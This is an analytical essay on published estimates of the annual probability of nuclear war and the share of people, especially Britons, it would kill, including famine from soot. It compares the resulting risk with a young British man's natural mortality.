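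Rodriguez would have preferred to combine the evidence by formal Bayesian updating, but took the simple average to save time. She called her results "deceptively precise". Readers suggested using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the largest number. This lowers the estimate for any nuclear war only to 0.83%, but cuts the estimate for a US-Russia war by two thirds, to 0.13%.

The nuclear policy researcher J. Peter Scoblic thought 0.38% was too low. In 2022 he proposed 0.65% for conditions before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because most US-Russian arms control agreements had collapsed. For the year after the invasion, he estimated a 5% chance of conventional war between Russia and NATO and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear, which together give a 1.25% chance of nuclear war. He was responding to the forecasting team Samotsvety, whose figure of 0.8% was fairly close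 to his. They disagreed more about what would follow the first explosion. Samotsvety gave an 18% chance that Russia would then hit London, while Scoblic gave 65%, so his overall estimate of the risk to London was nearly six times theirs.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2024

The largest survey of nuclear specialists on this question is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts, 41 superforecasters and a separate sample of 401 members of the public for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among the public.

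The root calculation used to find the break-even values for natural mortality also converts these forecasts into constant annual rates. The participants answered in spring 2024, about 21 years before the deadline. The experts' rate is 0.24% a year, since the 21st root of 0.95 is 0.99756. The rate is 0.05% for the superforecasters and 0.5% for the public.

Answers varied widely around the median in both groups. The middle half of the experts gave answers between 1% and 18.5%, or 0.05% to 0.97% a year. The middle half of the superforecasters ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%, or 0.007% to 0.11% a year. Roughly a quarter of the experts therefore gave answers at or below the typical superforecaster's.

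It is unclear whether the experts or the superforecasters are more reliable. The experts know far more about nuclear weapons, but people who think nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to spend a career on it. Experts who chose to answer questions about Korea attributed 28% of the danger to the peninsula, compared with 20% among other experts, which may reflect either knowledge or preoccupation. The superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, though Williams and colleagues concede that most of the evidence for such skill comes from forecasts one to six months ahead. Kwong and colleagues found no relationship between participants' fields and their estimates, but the estimates varied so much that they could easily have missed one.

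In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that, by 2050, nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast was 1.83% among the 88 superforecasters and 3.4% among the 13 nuclear experts, or about 0.06% and 0.12% a year.

### One bomb, ten million deaths or a tenth of humanity

Superforecasters in 2022 gave a war that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, roughly the same annual probability as superforecasters in 2024 gave a war that kills at least ten million. The larger war cannot be more likely, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills ten million. The two groups may have held different views, or people may not distinguish well between sizes of catastrophe when the probabilities are this small.

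Within a single survey, the estimates do fall as the event gets worse, as they should:

| Event | Whose estimate | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 deaths from one use | 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.50% |
| | 2022 tournament, nuclear experts | 0.56% |
| At least 1 million deaths | Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | 0.39% |
| US-Russia exchange of any size | Rodriguez's average | 0.38% |
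| More than 10 million deaths | Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 0.05% |
| | Williams and colleagues, experts | 0.24% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dead | 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.06% |
| | 2022 tournament, nuclear experts | 0.12% |
| At least 1 billion deaths | Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | 0.12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.001% |
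| | 2022 tournament, nuclear experts | 0.007% |

(Only four nuclear experts answered the question about 1,000 deaths.)

A person's annual risk of dying in a given kind of nuclear war is the probability of that kind of war multiplied by the share of humanity it would kill. The easiest mistake is to multiply the 1.1% annual probability of any nuclear war by the share that a full war between the United States and Russia would kill. This overstates the risk because the 1.1% includes a single bomb on a single city, which nearly everyone in the world would survive.

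A catastrophic nuclear war would not necessarily be between Russia and the United States. Williams and colleagues asked experts which conflict would be the cause if nuclear weapons killed ten million people. The typical expert gave Russia and NATO only a 20% to 25% chance, and spread the rest over China and the United States, Korea, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and other cases. A quarter of the 0.24% annual risk is 0.06% a year, less than a sixth of Rodriguez's figure for a US-Russia exchange. Some of that gap must arise because the lower figure counts only wars that kill at least ten million people. But an exchange between the two largest arsenals could easily kill that many, so the experts in 2024 probably also thought such an exchange less likely than Rodriguez's average implies.

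### Whether survivors can learn from a quiet record

Baum and colleagues question every estimate of the risk that relies on the decades without nuclear war. If a large enough nuclear war had happened, most people now alive would not be here to make one. The record that survivors see is bound to look reassuring, so estimates based on it may be too low.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of low risk if such a war would have left few or no survivors. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war by now was 50% on one theory and 5% on another. Ordinarily, 81 years without one would favour the second theory by 95 to 50, or 1.9 to 1. But if any nuclear war would have killed everyone, all observers would see a record without war under either theory, so the record would favour neither.

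Now suppose that the war would have killed half of humanity. On the dangerous theory, for every 100 people in a history without war there are 50 in a history with one, so two thirds of all observers see peace. On the safer theory, 97% do. The record then favours the safer theory by about 1.5 to 1. It is weaker evidence than it appears, but still evidence. (This treats a person as equally likely to be any of the observers in either history, which philosophers dispute, and it ignores births after the war.)

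The objection therefore applies fully only to someone who infers from the long peace that nuclear extinction is unlikely. Scouras sees no credible scenario in which a nuclear war kills everybody, and if he is right, that case never arises. A regional nuclear war or the loss of one city would have left almost everyone alive to record it, so the absence of such events since 1945 is nearly unbiased evidence of how likely they are. The objection also applies less to models like Hellman's, which do not estimate the chance of escalation by counting quiet years.

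### False precision

In October 2022, with Russia threatening Ukraine and its allies, commentators put the chance of nuclear use at 10% to 20%, 20% to 25% and, in one case, 16.8%. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* responds to these estimates with an argument that also applies to calmer years. There have been too few nuclear wars to calculate a frequency. An analyst can instead make a Bayesian estimate, starting from a personal judgement and adjusting it as news arrives. But such an estimate describes the analyst's state of mind rather than anything in the Kremlin, and nobody can settle which of two such estimates is right. Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates differed by a factor of at least thirty, even though the two men had much the same information.

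The commentary adds that estimates of the risk tend to rise more easily than they fall, because leaders make nuclear threats in public to gain leverage, while much of the effort to calm a crisis takes place in private. Brookings advises describing the risk in relative terms, such as "more than yesterday", and studying the paths to war without attaching probabilities to them.

Williams and colleagues argue that words express probabilities less well than numbers do, though they accept that numbers can suggest more certainty than the forecaster has. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at 30% but told Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as favourable odds. In a 2018 survey, readers interpreted "a real possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%. Another 2018 study found that forecasts became less accurate when researchers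 rounded them into broad bands like those that words express.

Some subjective estimates can be checked against events once the period they cover has ended. In 2004 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and William Perry, a former US defence secretary, each gave even odds of a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade. The decade passed without one. That does not refute a forecast of 50%, and it is very weak evidence against Lugar's 20%, but a forecaster who keeps predicting attacks that don't occur will eventually lose credibility.

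The objection is a good reason to distrust the decimal places, but it doesn't justify leaving the estimates out of a comparison of causes of death. A cause with no estimate is in effect given a weight of zero, as nuclear war was in the 2022 calculation. A range of 0.05% to 1% a year reflects the uncertainty better than either 0.38% or no estimate.

### Why the rate is not really constant

The conversion to annual rates assumes that nuclear war is equally likely every year. Nobody has found this to be true, but an assumption is needed because a forecast of 5% by 2045 doesn't specify how the risk is divided among the years.

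According to Baum and colleagues, the rate must vary because wars and false alarms become more frequent during a crisis, and leaders are more likely to respond to either with nuclear weapons. All four terms of their model rise together, so the risk can be many times higher in a crisis year than in a calm one. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, wrote that humanity had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before the invasion of Ukraine, and would play once a year for as long as the war lasted. With one bullet in six chambers, the annual risk rises from 1.1% to 17%.

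Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament held a milder version of the same belief. They gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and 4% by the end of 2030. That implies about 0.7% a year up to 2024 and 0.4% afterwards. Some teams argued that the period was unusually dangerous, and others replied that people always think so about the present. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the median forecasts imply nearly the same annual rate whether the deadline is 2030, 2050 or 2100. This is weak evidence that the risk is steady, because a forecaster who applies one rate to every deadline will produce the same pattern.

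A constant annual rate is adequate when only the thirty-year total matters. Twenty-nine calm years at 0.1% and one crisis year at 10% give a 12.6% chance of war, the same as thirty years at 0.45%. But a constant rate can be badly wrong for a particular year, and it spreads deaths evenly over a period in which they might all fall early or late. When nobody knows which rate is correct, averaging the candidates creates another problem, which affects the ranking of the risks.

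The rate also depends on what governments do. The typical expert in the 2024 survey put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and would multiply their estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3 if it happened. That would raise a 5% risk by 2045 to about 11.5%. The same panel thought that six policies together, including a secure crisis hotline linking all nuclear-armed states, would halve the risk. Participants with high estimates often mentioned the decline of arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, was due to expire in February 2026, but forecasters in 2024 could have known that. Its expiry is a reason to raise their estimates only if what has followed is worse than they expected.

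## What share of people a nuclear war would kill

The casualty fraction for nuclear war has to cover everything from one bomb on an airfield to thousands of warheads on cities, so it is an average over wars of different sizes:

f = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + … + pₙ × dₙ

Here p₁ is the chance that a nuclear war, if one happens, is of the first size, and d₁ is the share of the population that a war of that size kills. The chances for all the sizes add up to 1.

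In September 2023, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave odds that can serve as the p's. If at least one nuclear weapon explodes in an attack before 2050, they put the chance of at least 100 explosions at 39% and of at least 1,000 at 11%. That leaves 61% for wars with fewer than 100 and 28% for those in between. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the three sizes kill 0.1%, 5% and 50% of humanity. The average is then

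0.61 × 0.1% + 0.28 × 5% + 0.11 × 50% = 7%

The largest wars account for almost four fifths of this average, though only one war in nine is that large. The typical war in the example kills a thousandth of humanity. Vasco Grilo, who published an analysis of nuclear famine on the Effective Altruism Forum, fitted a curve to the same forecasts and got a median of 35 explosions but a mean of 342. The casualty fraction therefore depends mostly on how many people die in the worst wars, which is also what researchers disagree about most.

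### Blast, fire and fallout

The first deaths come from the blast, heat, fires and radiation, including fallout that drifts downwind. In her 2019 series for Rethink Priorities, Rodriguez estimated that these direct effects would kill 51 million people in a war between Russia and NATO, with a 90% interval of 30 to 75 million.

She treated attacks on nuclear forces separately from attacks on cities. For an American strike on Russia's forces, she started from a 2001 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, which estimated that 1,289 warheads would kill 8 to 12 million people. For a Russian strike on America's forces, she scaled down an estimate from 1986, when the Soviet arsenal was far larger. Including British and French deaths, she estimated that attacks on nuclear forces would kill 14 to 28 million people.

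Attacks on cities would kill more, about 48 million people in the United States and 56 million in Russia. But Rodriguez thought both governments would probably avoid them, since an attack on cities invites one in return. She put the chance that Russia would target American cities between 7% and 83%, and the chance that the United States would target Russian ones between 5% and 60%. These ranges are so wide that the 51 million figure is largely a guess about whether the two governments would spare each other's cities. If both were certain to attack cities, those attacks alone would kill about 104 million.

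Direct deaths rise much more slowly than the number of warheads. In her model, bombs on the ten most populous American targets kill almost 9 million people, those on the 51st to 60th kill just under 2 million, and those on the 241st to 250th kill 11,000.

Fifty-one million people are about 0.6% of humanity, but roughly 8% of the population of the United States, Russia, Britain and France. In a 2022 study of nuclear famine, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues assumed a much larger attack, with 4,400 warheads on urban targets in those four countries, Germany, Japan and China, and 360 million direct deaths. That is about 16% of the people in the seven countries and about 5% of the world. Even on this assumption, the direct effects wouldn't kill anywhere near half of humanity.

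Fallout doesn't change this share much. It is chiefly a danger to people in or downwind of the countries under attack. Scouras recounts that people in the 1950s feared it would drift around the planet and kill everyone, as in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, but scientists later found that its effects are limited in space, time and magnitude.

### The collapse of services

People who survive the explosions still need clean water, electricity, medicine and deliveries of food. A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electrical equipment over a large area. According to Scouras, the effects could range from minor disturbances to the collapse of the whole power grid.

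The best-known death tolls leave most of this out. Rodriguez did not consider the pulse. Xia and colleagues did not model shortages of fuel and fertiliser or the loss of infrastructure, and they warn that such local problems would probably dominate in the countries at war. Grilo excluded famine caused by ruined infrastructure. Harwell and Harwell suggested in a 1986 review, which Rodriguez cites, that farm output might fall by up to half without fertilisers, pesticides, fuel and machinery, even with normal weather. These omissions make the estimates too low, especially for people in countries that are attacked.

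### Famine after soot dims the sun

The largest death tolls come from a change in climate. Burning cities produce soot, and if a fire is fierce enough, hot air carries the soot into the stratosphere. There it is above the rain that would otherwise wash it out within days or weeks. Sunlight warms the dark particles, which lifts them higher. They spread around the world and block sunlight for years, so the land cools, rainfall declines and crops fail.

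Xia and colleagues simulated the effects of six quantities of soot, using a climate model, a crop model and a fishery model in sequence. Five of the quantities came from wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest came from a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. Average temperatures over farmland fell by 1.5°C at their lowest point in the mildest case and by 14.8°C in the worst. The modelled crops produced 7% fewer calories in the mildest case and around 90% fewer in the worst.

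| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads and yield | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
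| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are fractions of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the covered countries in 2010. Adding the two columns of deaths would count some people twice, because the famine model still includes people killed by the bombs among those who need food.

The last two columns depend on assumptions about behaviour as much as on physics. Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade stops, that people eat the stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain normally fed to animals goes to people instead. Each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can, and the rest get nothing. They also assumed that farmers do not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and that nobody produces substitutes such as seaweed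 on a large scale.

By the same method, ending food trade would leave about 5% of people, or some 350 million, unfed even with no war and normal harvests. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, where the extra animal feed makes up for part of the loss. The low end of the range therefore depends at least as much on the halt in trade as on soot.

If countries instead shared food equally across the world, gave all their crop-based animal feed to people and eliminated household food waste, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The same harvest could therefore lead to 2.5 billion deaths or, in principle, none. Neither extreme is likely. Governments restrict exports when harvests are poor, but a complete halt to international food trade for two years would be unprecedented. With 150 million tonnes, there would not be enough food however people shared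 it.

Rodriguez estimated in 2019 that famine after a US-Russia war would kill 5.5 billion people, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 7.5 billion. But she expected only about 31 million tonnes of soot, a fifth of the amount in the largest scenario of Xia and colleagues. Their table implies that about 25% of people would go without food at that level, compared with about 70% in her estimate. She drew her curve through a few earlier figures, one of which simply counted people who were already short of food or might become so, and she called this part extremely speculative. The later simulations are a better guide to famine at a given level of soot, so her 5.5 billion is probably much too high for the war she describes.

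### How many cities, how much fuel, how much smoke

Researchers estimate the amount of soot by multiplying the number of warheads that hit cities, the area each one burns, the fuel per unit of area, the share of the fuel that becomes soot and the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. An error in any of these changes the result at least proportionally.

The number of cities that would burn depends on whether the attackers target cities or nuclear forces. Rodriguez estimated that American cities hold about 18 grams of fuel per square centimetre, compared with at most 0.55 in the farmland and grassland around most missile silos. She therefore estimated that attacks on nuclear forces would together produce only about 9 million tonnes of soot, much of it from Moscow, Washington and bases near towns. She gave an 11% chance of more than 50 million tonnes, the level at which earlier researchers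 expected a catastrophic nuclear winter.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after such a catastrophe, expects more explosions. It argues that a government under attack has to use its land-based missiles and bombers before it loses them. A country that launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack may also aim at infrastructure, since it assumes the enemy's silos are already empty. These arguments about the size of the first exchange are reasonable, but they do not establish how many warheads would fall on cities.

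Researchers also disagree about how much soot from the fires would rise high enough to cool the planet. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small nuclear weapons. They concluded that significant global cooling was highly unlikely because little of the soot rose high enough. Bivens, a critic of the study, collects the objections in *Nuclear Famine*, a report for the campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. The simulated target was a suburb of Atlanta with a golf course and large gardens, and other scientists calculated that the team had underestimated the fuel in dense Asian cities at least tenfold. The simulated fire lasted 40 minutes, whereas the large city fires of the Second World War burned for hours or days. The team also chose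 weather conditions that prevented a firestorm, in which rising heat draws in winds of hurricane force.

Another Los Alamos assumption has the opposite effect and raises the soot estimate. The model turned all the carbon in the burned fuel into soot. David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, estimates that only 1% to 4% of burned material becomes soot, so Grilo calculates that the soot from the simulated fire should be about 47 times lower. CEARCH, a group that compares the cost-effectiveness of charitable causes, divided the Los Alamos figure by 30 in a report. ALLFED objected that a model unable to reproduce real firestorms is a poor starting point for such a correction. This objection seems right, because a fire that never becomes a firestorm may leave nearly all its smoke low enough for rain to remove, so too little fuel and too much soot per tonne do not simply cancel out.

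Large forest fires provide some evidence about how smoke rises. After fires in Canada in 2017, smoke climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres over two months as the sun heated the soot, and smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 stayed in the stratosphere for months. This confirms that soot can lift itself once it is high up, and Bivens takes it as refuting the Los Alamos findings. But by the figures of Xia and colleagues, those fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war they modelled. The fires also don't show how much soot a burning city would send up. Researchers have looked for cooling after the city fires of the Second World War, with inconclusive results.

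Soot per explosion was a more important unknown than the number of explosions when the CEARCH author tested both. His model originally gave a one in four chance that a war with at least 100 explosions would cool the world by more than 0.66°C. When he considered only wars with more than 1,000 explosions, that figure rose to 1.24°C. When he instead assumed that each explosion produces between 10% and 100% of the soot estimated by Brian Toon, a co-author of the 2022 famine study, the figure rose to 3°C.

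The US Congress ordered the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which considers four scenarios, from a single explosion to large exchanges, and identifies major uncertainties and missing data at every stage from fire to famine. It leaves out fallout, and recommends that research agencies fund different groups to run their models on the same cases to find where the results diverge. At the launch, the committee called for less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That would help in estimating the average share of people killed, which depends on the middle of the range as well as the top.

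The UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel in December 2024 to study the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and society. The panel has no findings yet, and its report is due in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

### From five billion famine deaths to 400 million

Grilo tried to combine the views of Toon's group and Los Alamos. He estimated that a large war, which he defined as at least 1,070 explosions, would produce 22 million tonnes of soot and a famine that would kill 4.4% of the world's population, or 392 million people. He has worked as a contractor for ALLFED but published the analysis in his own name. His figures are well below what ALLFED considers likely.

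| | Xia and colleagues, largest war | Grilo, large war |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads that explode on cities | 4,400 | about 450 (21.5% of 2,090) |
| Average yield | 100 kilotons | 189 kilotons |
| Soot in the stratosphere per kiloton | 340 tonnes | 260 tonnes |
| Total soot | 150 million tonnes | 22 million tonnes |
| Share of people who starve | 80% | 4.4% |

The two shares in the last row differ by a factor of 18. The lower amount of soot and the lower death rate for a given amount of soot each account for a factor of a little over four. With 22 million tonnes of soot, the table in Xia and colleagues implies that about 18% of people would go without food, rather than 80%. The soot total is lower mainly because Grilo expects a tenth as many warheads to hit cities. The lower death rate then reduces the share from 18% to 4.4%. Grilo considers the rate in the 2022 study too pessimistic.

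The similar figures for soot per kiloton are misleading because an attack with 4,400 warheads would hit many places outside dense cities, where there is much less to burn, and this lowers the average. For a few hundred warheads, the two schools differ greatly. Grilo reports that his estimate of famine deaths would be 8.3 times as high if he relied entirely on Toon's figures, and about an eighth as high if he relied entirely on Reisner's. That means roughly 3.2 billion deaths with Toon's figures and 47 million with Reisner's.

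Grilo's 392 million is the geometric mean of those two numbers, which is a reasonable central estimate but not an average. The casualty fraction is an average over everything that might happen, including the possibility that the more pessimistic scientists are right. Someone who gives each school an even chance of being right should therefore expect the ordinary mean, about 1.6 billion deaths, or 19% of the world's population. Grilo's treatment of the evidence supports a fraction much higher than 4.4%, at least for a reader who is undecided between Toon and Reisner.

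Grilo estimated that famine would kill 1.16 times as many people as the war would kill directly. This implies about 340 million direct deaths, and adding them brings the toll of his large war to 8% of humanity. If large wars kill 8% of people and middle-sized ones 1%, weighting by the Metaculus odds gives an average of about 1% for any nuclear war. If middle-sized wars instead kill 20% and large ones 80%, in line with Xia and colleagues, the average is about 14%.

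### Why a Briton's risk differs from the world average

World averages hide large differences between countries. Xia and colleagues calculated how much food each nuclear-armed country would have in the second year, without trade and with half of its animal feed diverted to people. From their British figures it is possible to estimate how many people Britain could feed. The estimate below applies each change to 2,855 kilocalories a day, the world's average supply per person, and divides the result by the ration of 1,911. (British supply is higher than the world average, but households waste some of it.)

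| Soot (million tonnes) | Change in British food supply | Britons without food | World population without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −13% | 0% | 14% |
| 27 | −27% | 0% | 21% |
| 37 | −51% | 26% | 31% |
| 47 | −72% | 58% | 37% |
| 150 | −94% | 92% | 80% |

After a smaller war, a Briton would be safer than the average person, because Britain can lose a quarter of its food before anyone has to starve, while some poor countries that depend on imports have no such margin. A larger war would put a Briton in more danger than average, because northern farms fail before tropical ones as the cooling gets worse. With 47 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, India would lose 18% of its food supply and the United States 79%.

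Trade would matter greatly to Britain in the middle of this range. With 47 million tonnes, France would still have 11% more food than in 2010, because it normally feeds so much grain to animals. If France sold its surplus, fewer Britons would starve than the 58% in the table. The model does not include such trade, and it might not happen in a war that had just destroyed French and British cities.

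The southern hemisphere would suffer least. Even with 150 million tonnes of soot, Australia could feed its population, since wheat provides about half of its calories without trade, and simulated wheat yields there rose or fell only slightly. The result for Australia depends partly on using spring wheat to represent all wheat. New Zealand would also do better than most countries. Both countries would probably receive many refugees and lose imports of fuel and machinery. But neither is attacked in that scenario, so Australia's casualty rate in a US-Russia war could be a small fraction of Britain's 92%.

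Britain is also a target, but evidence on how many people would die there is limited. Rodriguez assumed that strikes on British and French nuclear forces would kill 22% as many people as strikes on American ones. That is about 2 million people, or a little over 1% of the two countries' combined population. She later noted that she had wrongly placed some of the British and French weapons in silos, when most are on submarines. Her model of attacks on cities covered only American and Russian cities.

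### Whether the evidence supports 50% for a Briton

Rodriguez puts the annual probability of a US-Russia nuclear exchange at 0.38%. If such a war killed half of all Britons, a 23-year-old British man's risk of dying in one over the next thirty years would be about the same as his risk from natural mortality.

This fraction is too high to be an average over every kind of nuclear war, if the Metaculus odds are even roughly right. Only 39% of nuclear wars would involve 100 or more explosions. Even if all of those wars killed the entire British population, the average share of Britons killed would barely exceed 39%, and many of them would be fought in Asia.

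A war between Russia and NATO could kill 50% of Britons. By the method used in the table, Rodriguez's central figure of 31 million tonnes of soot would leave only about 5% of Britons without food. About 44 million tonnes would leave half without food, which is towards the upper end of her 90% interval. Alternatively, the 50% could be an average of wars that kill nearly all Britons and wars that kill very few.

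In 2022, Samotsvety put the chance of a Russian strike on London, once a nuclear war had begun, at 18%, and Scoblic put it at 65%. These forecasts help assess the second possibility. Suppose that a strike on London means a full attack on cities, and that few Britons die otherwise. If famine is as severe as in the worst case of Xia and colleagues, such an attack kills about 90% of Britons. If famine is as mild as in Grilo's estimate, the toll might be nearer 20%, with 16% from direct effects (the average for the seven countries under attack) and 4% from famine.

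| Chance that the war reaches London | 90% of Britons die in a full attack | 20% of Britons die in a full attack |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (Samotsvety) | 16% | 4% |
| 65% (Scoblic) | 59% | 13% |

Only the combination of Scoblic's pessimism about escalation and the worst famine reaches 50%. The other three combinations give between 4% and 16%. Weighting the four equally gives an expected share of about 23%.

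The 20% column is probably too low for Britain, though. It uses a direct death rate from a group of countries that includes China, where much of the population lives far from any likely target, and it leaves out deaths from the collapse of services. Under Scoblic's odds, a full attack would have to kill 77% of Britons for the overall fraction to reach 50%. If the famine were mild, hunger, disease and cold in a country without power or fuel would have to kill more than half the population to reach that 77%. The published models do not cover those deaths.

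## Why nuclear war can outrank natural mortality

The idea that a nuclear war might kill half of all Britons entered this comparison through a reader's reply. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022) compared AI only with ordinary causes of death. A reader, Jack_S, worried that this made every other catastrophe look trivial and asked for a caveat. Several people marked the comment as wrong, apparently because they thought AI was far more dangerous than anything else. Jack_S answered that AI might well account for most of the risk of extinction, but probably not for most of a person's chance of dying young.

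As a rough check, Jack_S put nuclear war into the same spreadsheet, with a 0.39% annual chance of an exchange between the United States and Russia and a 50% chance that a Briton would die in it. Nuclear war came out slightly above natural mortality over thirty years. Jack_S did not post the totals, but they are easy to rebuild. The personal annual risk is 0.39% × 50%, or 0.195%, and over thirty years that becomes

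1 − (1 − 0.00195)³⁰ = 5.7%

compared with the 5.3% for natural mortality in the 2022 calculation. The probability is close to the 0.38% published by Rethink Priorities, which would give 5.5%.

The formula has a small flaw because it applies the same 0.195% every year, even after a war has happened. A second such war within the thirty years is hard to imagine, since the first would use up or destroy much of both arsenals. If there can be at most one, the chance of a war within the period is 1 − (1 − 0.0039)³⁰, or 11.1%, and half of that is 5.5%, which still puts nuclear war slightly ahead of natural mortality.

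Allowing for competing risks slightly raises the risk of nuclear war relative to that of natural mortality. At the death rates in the ONS table for 2021 to 2023, with both risks present, a 23-year-old British man has a 5.6% chance of dying in a nuclear war and a 5.0% chance of dying of ordinary causes.

In the 2022 calculation, the main result was that AI accounted for 41% of early deaths, counting only AI and natural mortality. Adding nuclear war also lowers that share to about 25%, based on totals of 3.7% for AI, 5.3% for natural mortality and 5.7% for nuclear war.

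### A flat risk against a rising one

The risk of dying in a nuclear war can rival the risk from all ordinary causes combined for a man of 23, because he is very unlikely to die of any of those causes soon. His risk of natural death is 0.058% in the first year, less than a third of the 0.195% risk from nuclear war. The natural risk then rises with age while the modelled nuclear risk stays flat, and the two annual risks cross when he is 42.

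| Years from now | Natural mortality | Nuclear war | Nuclear risk divided by natural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 3.8% | 1.8 |
| 30 | 5.2% | 5.7% | 1.1 |
| 40 | 11.5% | 7.5% | 0.7 |

Nuclear war's lead over natural mortality peaks at 1.7 percentage points after about nineteen years, shrinks to half a point by the thirtieth year and disappears during the thirty-second. The ranking therefore depends on a horizon that AISafetyIsNotLongtermist chose for a different purpose. Jack_S would have found nuclear war almost twice as dangerous as natural mortality over 20 years, but less dangerous over 35.

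The man's age matters just as much. At 24, his risk of dying in a nuclear war over the following thirty years would still be slightly higher than his natural mortality, but at 25 his natural mortality would be the larger risk, at 6.0%. A British woman's death rates are lower, so natural mortality becomes her larger risk only at 31. At 23, her natural mortality is 3.0%, little more than half the nuclear risk.

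For a 65-year-old British man, natural mortality is more than six times the risk of dying in a nuclear war, even in the first year. Over thirty years, natural mortality reaches 92.6%, while the risk from nuclear war is only about 3.6% after accounting for the chance that he dies naturally first.

The flat line is based on the assumption that nuclear war would be equally likely to kill people of any age. Blast and fire kill people of all ages, but hunger, cold and the loss of medical care would probably kill the old and the very young first. If so, a man of 23 has a better chance of surviving than the average Briton, and the 50% figure fits him less well than it fits the country as a whole.

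### The casualty fraction it needs

For a British man of 23, the break-even personal risk is about 0.18% a year. Dividing this by 0.39% gives a break-even casualty fraction of 46%, or about 48% if there can be only one war. If a US-Russia exchange would kill a smaller share of Britons than that, natural mortality is the larger danger over thirty years. Jack_S's 50% is only a few points above break-even, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of nuclear deaths.

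The casualty fraction needed for nuclear war to outrank natural mortality depends on a person's age and sex. For a British woman of 23, whose break-even risk is 0.10% a year, 26% is enough. The fraction also depends on future death rates. If they keep falling at the pace ONS assumes for the long run, the man's natural mortality drops to about 4.2% and the fraction he needs drops to 37%. No casualty fraction is high enough for a British man of 34 or older, because his natural mortality over thirty years exceeds the 11.1% chance that the war happens.

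The annual probability of war matters even more, because published estimates of it differ by much more than a factor of two. The next table keeps the 50% fixed and varies only the probability. Its last column gives the share of Britons who would have to die for nuclear war to match natural mortality for the 23-year-old man.

| Source of the probability | Annual probability | Risk over thirty years | Casualty fraction needed |
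|---|---|---|---|
| Scoblic, for conditions before the invasion of Ukraine | 0.65% | 9.3% | 28% |
| Jack_S | 0.39% | 5.7% | 46% |
| Experts surveyed in 2024 | 0.24% | 3.5% | 75% |
| Geometric mean of Rodriguez's evidence | 0.13% | 1.9% | Impossible |
| Superforecasters surveyed in 2024 | 0.05% | 0.7% | Impossible |
| Superforecasters cited by Rodriguez | 0.01% | 0.15% | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that nuclear war would remain the smaller danger even if it killed every Briton. The two rows from 2024 cover any nuclear war with more than ten million deaths, and many of those wars would be fought in Asia. The average share of Britons killed across these wars should therefore be well below 50%, so the two rows overstate the danger of nuclear war to Britons.

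Lower casualty estimates also reverse the ranking, even with Jack_S's probability. Averaging optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about London and about famine gave an expected death toll of about 23% of Britons. The risk of death is then 0.09% a year, or 2.7% over thirty years, which is half the man's natural mortality but close to the woman's. Vasco Grilo's estimate that a large war would kill 8% of humanity reduces the thirty-year risk to 0.9%. Also using his 3.3% chance of a large war by 2050 reduces the average person's risk to about 0.01% a year, or 0.3% over thirty years.

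Jack_S acknowledged that other people's estimates were much lower but thought these inputs matched the general consensus. That was fair for the probability, which came from the best-known estimate at the time. The 50% is harder to defend because it requires pessimistic assumptions about both escalation and what follows it. The result is towards the upper end of what the evidence supports.

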